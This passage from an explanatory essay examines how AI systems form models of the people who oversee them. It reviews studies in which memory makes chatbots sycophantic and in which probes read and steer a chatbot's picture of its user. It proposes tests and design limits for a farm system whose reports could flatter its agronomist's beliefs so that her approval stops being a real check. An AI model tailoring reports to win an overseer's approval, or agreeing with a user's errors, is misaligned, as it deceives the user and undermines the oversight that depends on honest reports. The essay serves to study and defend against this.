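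Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to blank out places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring people's location fell only from about 86 percent to about 55 percent. The tool cut accuracy by 41 percentage points in the easiest cases, where people had more or less stated the fact, but by only 8 points in the hardest cases, of which there were few. Local phrases and passing remarks remained in the text, and no list of details to remove can cover all of those.

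These are early results from old models. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) applies a similar method to the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people, with identifying details removed. A language model predicts each person's age bracket, gender and country from the first 5 percent of their history, then the first 10 percent, and so on up to the whole history. The farm's designers could use this method to find out how many mornings of messages it takes to form a usable picture of the agronomist.

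A system trying to get the agronomist's signature would have little use for her age and country but more for her working habits, which a language model can also describe. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to split a conversation into two descriptions, one of the task and one of how the user generally phrases requests, divides a goal over several messages, gives feedback and supplies background. For the agronomist, the second description might be that she corrects numbers promptly but never asks for reasons.

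### Reading the picture and changing it

A model that can guess a user's traits when asked may still ignore them when it answers other questions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested this on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-source chatbot. They had language models play users of a stated age, gender, education or social class, then trained linear probes on the chatbot's internal values during these conversations. A linear probe multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the user is a child. The best probes picked the right category in 94 to 98 percent of conversations not used to train them.

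The researchers also changed the chatbot's picture of the user by shifting its internal values in the direction that a probe associated with a trait, without changing the user's question. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. The picture therefore affects what the chatbot tells people, including its factual claims.

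In a study with 19 people, the chatbot's model of their age, gender and education was right 78 percent of the time after six exchanges. Wrong models also affected the answers. The chatbot suggested dresses to one man while the probe classified him as a woman. A test for individual models should therefore look for differences in how a system treats people, whether or not its models of them are accurate.

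*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a method for reading and rewriting a compact representation of the user in several model families. The method had much stronger effects than a comparable way of shifting internal values. The paper also finds that separately trained models arrange their representations of users in similar ways, which may make probes easier to build for a new model. However, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests that a probe that worked on the first few messages may misread the fiftieth, because the model's internal representations can change as the conversation develops. Designers who use probes should therefore also compare what the system writes.

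### Memory and agreement

A system with a model of its user may start to tell her what she already believes. Researchers call this sycophancy, and several recent experiments test whether memory makes it worse.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked five models ten questions about personal quarrels. They took the questions from Reddit posts whose readers had found the poster at fault, and reworded them so that any student could have asked them. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a short profile that a program had extracted from those conversations. An answer counted as agreement if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

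| Model | Agreement without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

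These increases may be weaker evidence against models of particular people than they appear, because much of the effect may not depend on who the user is. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which could have encouraged agreement by itself. Adding unrelated conversations, with no information about any user, raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two language models the researchers checked, agreement did not depend significantly on how accurately the model represented the student's personality.

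Political explanations gave clearer evidence of an individual effect. Students rated how closely the models' explanations of policy reflected their own views. Context made no significant difference on average, but explanations moved towards a student's views when the model had inferred those views correctly. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model understood a student's views very accurately than when it had no understanding of them.

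Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared memory programs with plain chat history. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception, then asked the model a question that the misconception would lead it to get wrong. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when given the full conversation and 41.2 percent of the time with Mem0, a commercial memory program. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1 to 3.5 percent.

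Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 remembered items and 47 tokens per moral question, but this text had far more effect than the whole conversation did. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to save the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. When they replaced the saved items with a summary of both sides, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 percent. When the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 was only 6.9 percent.

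The label "memory" also seems to matter. Presenting the ordinary conversation to the model as a set of memories raised agreement on moral questions from 12.6 to 21.4 percent. Memories can also help. When the user's stored views were right, the model often gave correct answers where it would otherwise have been wrong.

Suppose the farm's agronomist once remarked that the east field drains well. The memory program saves her remark but not the system's reply that two sensors there had been wet for a week. A month later, the report describes the east field as well drained, and she approves it because it matches what she believes. Her approval is no longer much of a check, because the report presents her own opinion as a finding. This can happen even if the system has no insight into her character.

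*PersistBench* (2026) separates three ways in which stored profiles produce agreement: the model repeats the user's beliefs, flatters her self-image, or defers to expertise she has claimed. Deference to expertise is a particular problem with overseers, because they are chosen for their expertise. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system correctly applies or sets aside a stored belief, preference or decision in a new task. For example, the system should apply the agronomist's preference for litres over gallons in every report, but it should rely on the sensors over her belief about the drains.

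### A manager who sends only codes

The planner described earlier receives one of 300 coded commands instead of a sentence, and none of the codes contains information about the manager. But she still chooses which commands to send, in what order and when.

Suppose she sends eight different commands every morning, at some minute between five and seven. The eight can come in 40,320 orders, so the order carries up to 15.3 bits. The minute carries up to 6.9 bits. The choice of eight commands from 300 carries up to about 50 bits, most of them presumably about the fields.

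Designers can remove the first two amounts with little effort by sorting the commands by field number and passing them to the planner at seven o'clock. If some jobs are urgent, they can add a one-bit priority mark to each command to preserve what the planner needs.

Information about the manager is harder to remove from her choice of tasks, because the planner has to receive the tasks. A manager who has the roadside field weeded every Thursday may be expecting the owner on Friday. If she orders a second soil reading whenever the first one is dry, she probably distrusts the sensor. Her corrections reveal even more. If she changes 20 minutes of watering to 25 week after week, she thinks the system waters too little, and a planner that kept a record could learn to propose 25 before she asks. That might be a convenience if the carrots need the water, or the beginning of telling her what she wants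 to hear if they don't.

Free text adds much more. Suppose the manager writes each command as a 20-word sentence and chooses each word from two equally natural options. Her wording then carries up to 20 bits per sentence beyond the command itself, or 160 bits a morning, and nobody can sort those bits into a neutral order. Translating the text into codes would help more than anonymising it, because a formal language lets through only what it has codes for. An anonymiser deletes only the kinds of detail on its list, which is how so much location information survived in the Reddit comments.

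The translation program still receives her sentences, so it should discard each one after use. The same rule should cover signals she never types, such as the time she spends on each screen or pulse readings like those in the headset study by Wei and colleagues.

### Swapping the agronomist

The swap test suggested earlier gives a system the same field data with different readers' histories. Designers can quantify the result by measuring I(P;O | T), the mutual information between the person P and the output O for a given task T. If it is zero, the report contains no information about whose history the system had.

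Suppose the designers run the system on the field data from one day in June, 100 times with agronomist A's history and 100 times with agronomist B's. They record whether each report opens with good news.

| History | Opens with good news | Opens with something else |
|---|---|---|
| Agronomist A | 80 | 20 |
| Agronomist B | 40 | 60 |
| Both | 120 | 80 |

Across both histories, 60 percent of reports open with good news, so the uncertainty about the opening is 0.971 bits. It is 0.722 bits for A's reports and 0.971 for B's, an average of 0.846. The difference is the mutual information:

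I(P;O | T) = 0.971 − 0.846 = 0.125 bits

The maximum with two equally common histories is 1 bit. Someone who saw only a report's opening, and guessed history A whenever it gave good news, would be right 70 percent of the time.

Samples of this size show about 0.004 bits of mutual information on average even when there is no real difference. To check whether chance explains the result, the designers can shuffle the names among the 200 reports several thousand times and count how often they get 0.125 bits or more, which here would almost never happen. They should then repeat the test with data from other days, since a system might treat the two alike in good weather and differently in a drought.

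A positive result does not by itself show manipulation, because the system may be following a declared preference. B may have asked for the day's problems to come first, for example. The designers can control for this by giving both histories the same settings before the test, so that any remaining difference is one nobody requested.

A result of zero also doesn't rule out that the report depends on the history, because the test measures only the opening and the system may vary the order of the pages instead. Measuring one feature can never overstate the information in the whole report, but it can miss nearly all of it. A better test trains a separate program to guess the history from the full text, though that program could fail even if the text does contain information about the history.

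The system may also have fitted its wording to one agronomist during training, and exchanging histories would not reveal that. To detect this, designers would have to train another copy on a different farm's verdicts and compare the two.

Lastly, a system can respond to having a history, regardless of whose it is. Suppose it opens with good news in 20 percent of reports when it has no history and in 80 percent when it has anyone's. Exchanging A for a third agronomist, C, then gives zero bits, although adding a history changes the opening of 60 reports in every 100. To detect effects of this kind, a swap test needs two controls, one with no context and one with unrelated conversations. The experiment by Jain and colleagues included both.

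### Why the test stops at the individual

The swap test cannot detect a system's use of facts about people in general. Suppose readers everywhere pay less attention to the last page of a long report, and the system puts bad news there. The bad news will stay on the last page whichever agronomist the designers swap in.

Two variables can have mutual information above zero only if both vary. Agronomists on different farms skip different pages, so the page skipped can have mutual information with the system's output. People tire of long reports on every farm, so that fact has zero mutual information with any output, even if the system uses it in every report it writes.

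The scheme raised under Christiano's 2021 post, in which a second network (the adversary) tries to extract hidden facts from the system's internal state, runs into the same obstacle, but it works for facts about particular people. In the earlier example, 30 percent of the agronomists skip page eight, the most commonly skipped page. An adversary guessing which page each agronomist skips from the general figures alone does best by always answering "page eight", and is right 30 percent of the time. If it is right 60 percent of the time when it can also read the system's internal state, that state must contain information about individual agronomists.

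There is no such baseline for a fact about everyone. Once the adversary has learned that readers tire, it answers correctly on every farm, with or without access to the system. Keeping the adversary too weak to learn this fact may let the system hide it, as described earlier.

Garrabrant called the measure he thought was still missing "logical mutual information". The name suggests a way to talk about uncertainty over fixed facts. The thousandth digit of the square root of 7 is fixed, but anyone who hasn't calculated it is uncertain about it, and a partial calculation could reduce that uncertainty. Similarly, one might ask how much a system's internal state would help a reasoner who hadn't yet worked out what people are like. The answer would depend on what that reasoner already knew and how long it had to think. Until someone specifies both, designers can't use the idea as a test.

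The designers can, however, vary some general facts in simulation. For example, they could train one copy of the system on simulated readers who neglect the last page and another on simulated readers who neglect the first. If the first copy starts putting bad news on the last page and the second starts putting it on the first page, the system is learning from training where readers fail to look. If both copies put it on the last page, the system probably had the habit before this training, perhaps from human text, or the form of the report favours that placement. The test covers only facts the designers think of varying, and it requires twice as much training, but it measures a kind of information that the swap test misses.

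### Four limits and what they cost

Designers can also restrict what the system receives and what it writes, which reduces how much they have to detect afterwards.

| Limit | Human information it removes | What the farm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal task files | Wording, tone and asides, plus order and timing if designers sort and batch the commands | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| No memory between sessions | Any individual model that would have outlasted the session | Adjustments that the agronomist now has to repeat |
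| No response-dependent terms | The task's demand for predictions of how readers will react | Explanations and maps that the system fits to its readers |
| Reports in a fixed format | None directly, but the system can no longer use what it has to choose words or layout | Warnings that the form has no place for |

Designers can make formal task files less rigid by adding a list of, say, 20 exceptions the manager might need, such as "spare the hedge". That raises the number of possible commands from 300 to 6,000 and the most that one command can carry from 8.2 to 12.6 bits, still far less than a sentence in her own words could carry. The main drawback is that when something happens that the list doesn't cover, she has to telephone a person instead.

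A ban on memory works only if sessions are short, because the chatbot in the 2024 study had formed a fairly accurate model of its users after six exchanges. On the farm, a session could consist of one schedule and one signature. The system would then forget every correction overnight, which would soon exasperate the agronomist. Most of her corrections are about the farm, though, and designers can save those as facts without her name. For example, "The clover in field three is a crop" should go in the table of weeds. Her view that the east field drains well should become a request to inspect the drains, so that the next report contains the inspector's findings.

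Leaving out response-dependent terms means that the designers, rather than the system, have to make the map readable. They settle its colours and lettering in advance, so the system has no standard of clarity to pursue. This works well for a map that looks much the same every day, but badly for an explanation of an unusual decision, where the right words depend on what the reader has misunderstood.

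The fixed format probably offers the farm the most protection for its cost. The other three limits do little about the general information on people that a language model already contains, but a form with a set place for every sensor reading leaves the model almost no way to use it. The readings should come straight from the sensors so that the planner cannot select among them. For surprises, the form can include a space for an unedited photograph and a map reference. If the planner found a fallen tree in the north field, it would send the agronomist a picture and leave her to work out what the tree meant for the watering.
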